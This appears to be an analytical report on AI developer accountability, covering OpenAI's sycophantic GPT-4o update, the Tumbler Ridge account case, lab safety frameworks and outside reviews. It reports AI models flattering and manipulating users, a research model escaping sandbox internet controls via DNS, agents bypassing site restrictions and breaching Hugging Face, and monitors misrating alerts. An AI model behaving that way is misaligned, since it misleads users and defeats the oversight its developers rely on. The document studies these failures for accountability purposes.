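OpenAI staff had examined a warning and decided against the stronger response at least twice before June 2026, when on-call staff advised against stopping the hacking evaluation. In April 2025, the company launched an update to its GPT-4o model despite some testers' doubts, and withdrew it within days. In June 2025, it banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about violence but didn't tell the police. That user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

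### A model that flattered its users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April update made this tendency noticeably worse. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers by combining several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

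Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Experienced staff talked to the model too, and some said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI hadn't explicitly made sycophancy part of this hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy either, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

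OpenAI therefore had to weigh good results against a vague unease. It launched the update because of the users' reactions, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI lacked the relevant evaluation and, by rule or habit, let good numbers outweigh testers' doubts. These two failures need different repairs. The user trial was also a weaker check than it seemed, because one of its measures was thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just started using in training. A model trained to win approval would probably score well on that measure whether it had become more helpful or more flattering.

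A sycophancy evaluation alone might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI already had evaluations for deception and for hallucination, where a model makes things up, but it used them more to track progress than to block releases. It could also have given the user ratings more weight than a bad sycophancy score. A rule that gave testers' concerns more weight might have worked without a new evaluation, for instance by delaying the launch until someone found out what felt wrong. But testers may dislike a new version just because it is unfamiliar, so a company that stopped for every doubt would delay many harmless updates. The evaluation and the rule would probably have been more useful together, which fits the complementarity claim, though this conclusion is counterfactual.

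OpenAI had set aside its testers' doubts, but it acted within three days of finishing the rollout, once it had stronger evidence. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday user feedback and the company's own data had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Whether the changes held

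OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and user trials looked good.

There is good evidence that OpenAI kept the first promise. In the safety document it published with GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the new model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). Early measurements of real conversations showed sycophancy falling by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they show that the company had started to measure sycophancy both before and after release.

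The second promise is much harder to check. The best evidence would be a launch that OpenAI held back because testers had doubts even though the numbers looked good, and the company doesn't seem to have described one. Users' preferences still mattered. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, many people protested, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days, despite its worse sycophancy score. Because GPT-4o was an existing model, this didn't break the promise about launches, but it shows how strong the pressure to please users can be.

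### The account that OpenAI banned

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described in a letter to Canada's AI minister how OpenAI handled the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account, but OpenAI did not refer the case to the police because it did not see the "credible and imminent planning" it required.

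On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and younger half-brother at home, then five pupils and a member of staff at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account only after the police released her name. Its system for catching banned users who came back had missed her.

The monitoring tool worked in June, and people acted on what it found by banning her. But the ban depended on a second tool to keep her out, and that tool failed. A ban can also leave a company knowing less about a dangerous person than before, if the person moves to an account that nobody connects with the old one.

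O'Leary says OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a person planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police. It also promised Canadian police a direct contact and said it would periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated system.

The letter dates some of this work to "several months" earlier, so OpenAI may have begun loosening its criteria before the shooting. If so, it could have reviewed the accounts it had recently banned but not reported. A company that changes its threshold has reason to review borderline cases, since its old decisions no longer match its view of the risk.

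Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have received it about eight months beforehand and would have had to decide what to do with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April 2026. The suits accuse the company of failing to warn the police and of aiding the attack. They also allege that GPT-4o played a crucial role (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update to that model more than a month before it banned the account, so the allegation covers more than that update.

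Thirty people who were at the school during the attack filed further suits in September. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), they allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the user a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police. They claim that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Altman ratified the decision, which means the plaintiff believes this but doesn't know it first-hand.

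OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond that Lehane had no part in the original decision, that political and public relations concerns play no role, and that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, not Lehane. In the statement as quoted, Kwon doesn't say whether any investigator recommended a referral.

The remedy depends on which side is right. If OpenAI is right, its staff applied a threshold that was too high, and better criteria should help. If the plaintiffs are right, others could overrule the people trained to assess threats, and new criteria would achieve little until that changed. Either way, the decision stayed inside the company. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the people checking safety systems are the same ones who make money from them.

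The courts have not settled any of these claims. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI's exit from mediation for the September suits, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI then filed dozens of motions to dismiss, Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). It argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases because they involve the province's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. No court seems to have ruled on those motions yet.

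The province itself sued in California on September 21. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province also alleges OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the user's chat history.

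Much of that history should soon be public. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3 a federal judge ordered that the chat logs be released on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The logs may help outsiders judge what the reviewers could have known in June 2025, but they won't show who inside OpenAI recommended what.

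### The case for a high threshold

ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, very few of whom are planning an attack. Some of the rest write crime novels, play violent games or say things in anger. Even with an excellent detector, most of the people flagged would therefore be harmless.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one user in a million plans violence. A detector flags 99 per cent of these users and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Among 100 million users, 100 are planning violence, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags about 100,000 people who aren't. The chance that a flagged user is a real case is

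p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of users planning violence, s is the share of those users whom the detector flags, and f is the share of other users whom it flags. With these figures, it comes to about one in 1,000.

Catching the last 1 per cent of real cases would barely change this. Cutting false flags to a tenth of their current number would raise the chance that a flag is correct to about one in 100, but most reports to the police would still be about innocent people.

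Human reviewers can improve the odds further. Suppose they use either a loose rule, under which the risk only has to seem credible, or a strict one, under which there must also be signs of a target, means and timing. The figures for both rules are invented too.

| Whom the company reports | Real cases reported, out of 100 | Other people reported | Chance that a report is a real case |
|---|---|---|---|
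| Everyone the detector flags | 99 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Those who meet the loose rule | 89 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Those who meet the strict rule | 50 | 50 | 1 in 2 |

The loose rule finds about 40 more real cases than the strict rule but reports another 950 innocent people to the police, or 24 for each extra real case. Reporting every flag would find about ten more real cases than the loose rule but report another 99,000 innocent people, or about 10,000 for each extra real case. The loose rule is therefore the best of the three if the good done by reporting a real case is between 24 and 10,000 times the harm done by reporting an innocent person.

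That harm can be serious. The police learn what someone said in a private conversation, and may turn up at the home of someone already in distress. Users who expect this may stop confiding in the chatbot, or switch to a model on their own computer that nobody monitors. The police would also struggle to find 99 dangerous people among 100,000 reports, so reporting everyone could prevent fewer attacks than reporting a few. O'Leary defends OpenAI's caution partly on privacy grounds, noting that the vast majority of its users do nothing wrong.

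But the value of a report depends on what the police can do with it. If they can prevent one reported attack in ten, a report is worth only a tenth as much as preventing an attack. Even so, a mass shooting is so terrible that the loose rule could easily be justified.

A company therefore needs to answer for both false alarms and missed dangers, rather than be made to act on every alert. Someone who answers only for missed attacks has a reason to report everybody, because false alarms harm other people, while someone who answers only for privacy complaints has a reason to report nobody. Answering for both means choosing a threshold in advance, giving reasons for it, and counting how many people the company wrongly reports as well as how many dangers it misses. O'Leary's letter gives no such figures. O'Leary writes that the new rule would have caught the Tumbler Ridge user, but not how many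 harmless people would be reported to the police under the same rule.

The right threshold also depends on the response. Let B be the good done by acting on a true warning and C the harm done by acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile if the chance that the warning is true is above

C / (B + C).

For the GPT-4o update, a false alarm would have done little more than delay the launch. If launching a harmful update is ten times as bad as delaying a good one, OpenAI should wait whenever the chance of harm is above one in 11, or about 9 per cent. If several experienced testers feel that something is off, that could plausibly be enough to justify waiting. Reporting someone to the police is much harder to undo, and a mistake mainly harms a person who has no say in the decision. It makes sense to require better evidence for that than for delaying an update or pausing a test.

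Given what OpenAI knew at the time, this makes the April launch harder to defend than the later decision, although the later decision may have had far worse consequences. That judgment would change if the lawsuits are right that trained investigators had already found a credible threat, because a real case would then have been much more likely than with an ordinary flag.

### Judging a warning after the disaster

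People who know an outcome tend to think they would have predicted it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked some people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and told others that the city had decided not to and a flood had followed. About three-quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of the second group judged the city's decision negligent.

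Jurors in the Tumbler Ridge cases would be in the position of the second group, as is anyone who reads the chat logs now. A remark about guns that looks like an obvious warning today may have looked much like thousands of others in June 2025.

OpenAI's claim about its new rule has a similar weakness. Any company can loosen a rule until it covers a known case. OpenAI can show that the new rule is better only if it works on cases whose outcome nobody knew when the rule was applied.

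These warnings are also a biased sample because, as with the Hugging Face breach, they became public only because something went badly wrong. Cases where staff rightly dismissed a false alarm, or acted on a real warning and prevented harm, don't make the news.

Suppose a careful company receives 1,000 serious warnings a year, 20 of them real. It acts on 18 of the real ones and misses two, and both misses lead to public disasters. A careless company with the same warnings acts on two and misses 18. If the news covers only disasters, the public hears only about the real warnings that either company missed. The number of disasters is more informative, but a company with two disasters may have handled 18 other dangers well, or may have faced only two dangers and missed both.

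Public incidents are still useful for finding out how a warning can fail. For example, a user trial can reward flattery, or a banned user can return unnoticed.

Companies' own accounts can instead favor successes. OpenAI publishes reports about malicious users it has caught, and it has good reason to prefer those cases to the ones it dismissed. A fair sample would have to be drawn at random from all warnings, including those that staff dismissed, before anyone knew the outcomes, so adding more success stories to the disasters wouldn't produce one.

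OpenAI could also test its June 2025 decision more fairly than a jury can. It could remove the names from the conversations, mix them with those of other users it banned around the same time, and ask outside experts in threat assessment which users they would report. If most of them picked this user and few others, the old threshold would be hard to defend. If they also picked hundreds of people who never hurt anyone, the decision would look more reasonable and the new rule's drawbacks would look larger. The test would need experts who couldn't recognize the case, and they will be harder to find once the logs are public.

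## Lab safety frameworks: what was promised and what was done

In both cases, OpenAI staff had to decide, after the warning arrived, how much evidence was enough. A safety framework is meant to settle this beforehand. It is a developer's published policy on which risks call for which tests, safeguards and decisions. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within about eight months. After a 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul, the number of such policies grew to twelve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares and scores all twelve.

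### How a test result becomes a decision

A framework's central rules have an if-then form. Anthropic's rule for weapons set the threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Staff tested new models against that threshold, and if a model reached it, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, against misuse of the model and theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the network). Named executives decided whether the evidence was good enough to proceed. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company had to hold the model back and, in the extreme case, stop training.

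Stelling and colleagues describe an ideal framework that pairs a measurement of the danger with a measurement of the safeguard. In an invented example, if a model doubles a novice's success at a laboratory task, the developer's filters must block 99.9 per cent of test attacks. The developer should be able to show why blocking that share keeps the remaining risk below a stated limit, and should commit to pausing if the filters can't reach the required figure.

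The three leading developers differ in who makes the decision and what happens when a safeguard is missing.

| | Anthropic, version 3.3 (May 2026) | OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Google DeepMind, version of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
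| Who oversees the decision | Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Company's own councils |
| If a safeguard is missing | Company must publish the gap; it may pause | No release at the High level; safeguards also required during development at the Critical level | No general release until the governance body accepts the safety case |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

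At OpenAI, an advisory group of senior staff reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The group then judges the remaining risk and tells the company's leaders whether the model is safe enough to release, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. The leaders can reject that advice, according to the *Preparedness Framework*. The group can therefore recommend stopping a release but not order it, which is the distinction Rosenbacke and colleagues draw between real and apparent authority.

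Anthropic has given more power to people outside its management. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose most of its board. According to Anthropic, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports since April 2026, and it must approve the reviewers. The company also has a formal channel for staff to report breaches of the policy, a ban on retaliation, and an informal way to ask whether something might be a breach. The informal option could matter most in practice, since an engineer who is unsure may not want to accuse anyone.

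### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The gap between that score and the median is largest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

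| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Low scores for governance are harder to excuse than low scores for risk analysis. Developers may be unable to measure some risks well because the science is immature, but they can appoint a risk officer today, as banks do. At least one company has already written down most of the governance practices the study looked for.

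The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. They also left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, so an employee with a serious warning could not tell from the framework who was able to stop the work.

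These scores measure only what companies have written. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ from the documents, that they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. The benchmark comes largely from earlier work by SaferAI, the group that ran the study, so a company with a different but sensible approach could score badly. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean more danger, because Cohere's models are much less capable than Anthropic's.

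The AI Safety Index, from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, uses 33 indicators in six areas to assess safety practices beyond the frameworks. It too grades mostly what companies disclose. Neither exercise counts accidents or shows that companies with better grades prevented more harm.

### When a test result led to stricter safeguards

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the clearest case of a framework working as intended. The company had not established through testing that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it couldn't rule that out, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. No incident had forced it to act. The rule, the safeguards and the people responsible were all in place before the results came in, which makes this a fairer test of accountability than most.

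Anthropic (2026) also says that the need to comply with its policy drove it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous answers, the same kind of filter that did well in the controlled tests. If so, a written commitment helped produce a tool that acts on what it detects. This is the company's own account, and a company worried enough to write the rule might have built the filters anyway. Still, the policy made safeguards a condition of launching, which gave product teams a reason to help finish them.

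On May 14, 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic also amended its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic calls the change a minor revision. It may have been realistic, but theft by an employee with trusted access is an obvious risk, and because the change came before the standard took effect, the company never had to meet the broader version.

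An earlier compliance review had a similar result. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, which the new policy extended to six months. Some tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as giving it several attempts. The company judged that none of the lapses had posed much safety risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. Publishing the lapses was useful, and few companies do it. But Anthropic itself wrote the policy, found the lapses, judged how serious they were and then relaxed the deadline it had missed.

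### OpenAI's slowdowns in 2026

OpenAI slowed or stopped work several times in 2026. The table sets these decisions beside Anthropic's in 2025.

| Decision | Test result | Written rule | Incident or other concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the weapons threshold | Required ASL-3 | None |
| OpenAI, reported July 20: staff access to a long-running model suspended | Missed the failures | None cited | Failures during internal use |
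| OpenAI, August 7: work on Astra slowed | Could not rule out the Critical level for hacking | Required safeguards during development | Hugging Face breach the month before |
| OpenAI, announced August 18: two-week pause in some training | Astra result contributed | Pause went beyond the framework | Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1: training and testing paused | None cited | Staff missed the time limit for stopping | A model reached the internet |
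| OpenAI, September 28: GPT-6.1 Astra delayed | None published | None cited | Researchers' concerns |

The framework's influence is clearest in OpenAI's August 7 decision to slow development of Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI said preliminary test results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, at which a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the slowdown would last until the company had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

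OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face breach, which would have made any company more careful. Astra had no part in the breach, yet OpenAI treated it differently from its other models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company extended its new monitoring of training and tests to every use of Astra with tools from August 7, the day it made its determination. The breach can explain the general tightening, but the extra requirement for Astra followed from the test result and the rule.

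The pause OpenAI announced on August 18 was more a response to the breach. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller ones. It cited the breach and the Astra result, and said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. The breach had exposed a gap in that framework because OpenAI had tied its High-level requirements to release, and it never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack.

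OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the pause, and in mid-August it still had many jobs stopped because they didn't meet the new security standard. Companies can evidently bear some delay for the sake of safety. But a model that breaks out of its sandbox also threatens its developer's secrets and reputation, so the episode is weaker evidence of what a company would give up to protect outsiders alone.

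### The first test of the 30-minute rule

OpenAI's rule to pause unless staff could disprove a top-level alert within 30 minutes faced its first test on September 20, when a research model in training got through the controls on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* gives the times from OpenAI's own incident report:

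- 9:50 a.m.: the model received its first reply from outside;
- 10:02: the monitoring system raised a top-level alert, which a person acknowledged within three minutes;
- 12:34 p.m.: staff stopped the run.

The rule called for a pause by about 10:32, so staff were two hours late. An automatic shutdown had failed, and OpenAI said that confusion over whether to end the run added to the delay. The tool gave good warning and someone saw it almost at once, but staff still didn't decide quickly, even though OpenAI had written the rule barely a month earlier. The review also found similar cases in which the monitor had rated the alert's severity too low, so the 30-minute limit would not have applied.

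The company's later response was much stronger. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and abandoned the run involved for a new one with better alignment training. It resumed work on October 1 after adding two independent layers of blocking. An incident triggered this response, not an evaluation threshold. The incident was much less harmful than the July breach, which suggests that OpenAI had become quicker to treat a warning as serious.

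A week into the pause, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that researchers had voiced concerns, and that the company had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorized behaviour. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to let staff's doubts block a launch even when the numbers looked good. This delay may be an example, but the company didn't publish the bar or the model's scores, so outsiders can't tell whether staff's doubts outweighed good results or the results were bad too. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure, since it announced the delay a day before technology executives met President Trump at the White House.

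OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case from that summer. The company gave some employees a model trained to work for long periods, then suspended access when the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment hadn't captured. OpenAI built new tests from those failures before restoring limited access. Here people noticed the danger first and then improved the tests, the reverse of the order that a framework assumes.

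### Taking the decision out of people's hands

OpenAI's rules from the autumn put more weight on technical systems and on evidence gathered in advance. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system behind its 35-second halt orders. The system works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on researchers remembering to build a stop function into each program. If the system fails, the models' output also stops.

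This fixes the delay in carrying out an order, but it wouldn't have resolved the confusion on September 20 about whether to give one. The automatic halt when a model reaches the internet removes that decision. For this one well-defined kind of alert, OpenAI has replaced human judgement, which failed in June and again in September, with a tool that acts on its own. This substitutes technology for accountability, which is sensible here because staff have little to deliberate about when a research model that isn't supposed to be online gets online.

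日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the November document *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that OpenAI's models must now pass a safety review before they move from research to use by staff, and again before public release. Before a model leaves the sandbox, the company tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of real programming work. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or hold back the release.

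It is less clear who can insist on this. The Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decision at each stage, and the board committee oversees it. In September, OpenAI wrote that companies should have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. A safety case that the company writes and accepts itself would mainly make staff set out their assumptions. That could be valuable, but outsiders can't yet enforce it as a condition.

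*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was also introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues. Under its current policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the advisory group settles disagreements. The need was clear, because an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June and the authorities heard about it only in September.

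### A dispute over what the framework required

A written rule helps only if people agree on what it means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as reaching the High level for hacking in its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework by releasing the model without the required safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

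OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that combined High hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, and it judged from indirect tests that this model couldn't work alone for long periods. No public ruling seems to have settled the matter.

Both readings could be sincere, but OpenAI had written the sentence, interpreted it and chosen the indirect tests. When the framework appeared, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already praised its clearer structure but objected that it generally didn't state how sure the company had to be that a safeguard worked, and so "isn't much of a commitment". By July, other OpenAI models were working for days without supervision and breaking into Hugging Face, so even if the narrower reading was correct, it had left a margin of only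 a few months.

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with California and European Union law. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model evades human oversight. A dispute over this document could end up before a regulator rather than remain an argument with a watchdog group.

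### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy amounted to a public promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the promise to stop if it couldn't provide those safeguards. The company now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes its safety goals in a roadmap and grades its own progress. Every three to six months, it also publishes a report on the risks of its models, including any gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry.

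Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests proved too ambiguous to show convincingly when a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels may be impossible for one company. The research organization RAND considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and thinks it would probably need help from national security agencies.

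These share the argument that if a careful developer stops while competitors continue with weaker safeguards, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose influence. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone.

Whether a careful company reduces risk by pausing depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose, using invented figures, that the careful company's models add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster and its rivals' models add 5. If the careful company pauses and its rivals' share stays at 5, the total falls from 7 points to 5. The pause increases the total only if the rivals' share rises above 7, for instance because they take on the careful company's customers and feel less pressure to match its standards.

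The argument is therefore strongest for a company whose own models add very little risk. But Anthropic's old pledge applied only when the company could not show that its risk was acceptable, and its own share might then be large. The argument also works equally well for every developer that thinks it is more careful than the rest, so several could use it to justify continuing at the same time. OpenAI has had a milder version since 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported that the company might adjust its requirements, cautiously and publicly, if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards tied to competitors could all fall together.

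Coordinating a slowdown would avoid the problem of acting alone. By September, Sam Altman had backed a call for slower development from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to TechSpot, this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. OpenAI also paused some training on its own twice. Each pause lasted about two weeks and concerned problems it knew how to fix, so the pauses don't refute Anthropic's argument about an open-ended stop, but they show that a leading company can halt some training and still compete.

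Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, treated the change as a question of trust, because Anthropic had benefited from how people reacted to promises it later withdrew. Some people may have taken jobs there, or defended the company in public, partly because of the pledge. His objection holds even if the new policy is wiser than the old one, because a promise to stop is useful mainly because it still applies when the people who made it think stopping is unwise.

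Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but the clause did not require it to do so. Version 3.2 gave the trust its powers over outside review, a real increase in scrutiny. METR reviewed one of the company's risk reports in October. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. By April Anthropic had also met two of its roadmap goals, by launching some ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Both are easy to verify, but they provide little evidence about whether its models had become safer.

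### Rules that a company can rewrite

A company that can change its framework will keep a commitment as long as keeping it costs less than publicly abandoning it. In a hypothetical case where dropping a commitment would cost $100 million in lost trust, staff and customers, the company has a reason to keep one that costs $20 million and to rewrite one that costs $1 billion. Anthropic's record fits this pattern. It kept its commitment to ASL-3, which it was able to implement "at reasonable costs", and dropped the commitment that might have required an indefinite pause.

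But safeguards tend to become more expensive as models become more dangerous, so a framework of this kind is most reliable for moderate risks and least reliable for the severe risks it was mainly written to address.

A safety framework is still a form of accountability, though a weak one. Staff can see from it which safeguards they need before a launch, and outsiders can compare it with the company's conduct. Without one, the Midas Project would have had no rule to cite, and nobody could have noticed that Anthropic had dropped a pledge. The Rajasthan health officials stopped penalizing absent nurses without changing the official rule. Anthropic, by contrast, published a new text with its reasons, and it marks the changed wording in most of its revisions. Stelling and colleagues found that some other companies had weakened commitments without clear justification.

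Safety promises would be more reliable if they were harder to abandon. A company could, for example, commit to getting an independent body's consent or giving notice before it weakens a promise. If Anthropic had owed the public six months' notice, its pledge to pause would have stayed in force until late August 2026. When the company disclosed that summer that its own models had hacked real systems during tests, it would have had to explain whether the pledge applied.

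## Outside reviews, audits and legal duties

When Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, it promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. On misalignment, it argues that the models probably lack strong abilities to do harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

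The company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its first report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, which shows that even an automatic filter needs someone to check that it is working. Because of the gap, the company judged a chemical and biological risk more severe.

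### METR's review of the August report

On October 20, METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but thought this was mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

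Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of attempting something catastrophic in a given year, is capable enough to succeed in 1 per cent of attempts, and has safeguards that miss half of them. The yearly chance of disaster is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. If a later model were capable enough to succeed in half its attempts and nothing else changed, the chance would be one in 40. Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly in larger models as a limitation of its analysis. We can therefore learn little from METR's agreement about how well the safety tools would work on a more capable model.

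METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its feedback. The company doesn't seem to have published a reply to their criticisms. It had announced five days earlier that METR would get much more access in future.

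### What the reviews have changed

The outside review with the clearest effect on Anthropic came in May, when METR (2026) assessed the company's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk.

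METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the public report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR found an error and a weak argument in the report and expected Anthropic to revise it. Anthropic had apparently agreed to fix the text, but nothing suggests that it changed how it built or used its models.

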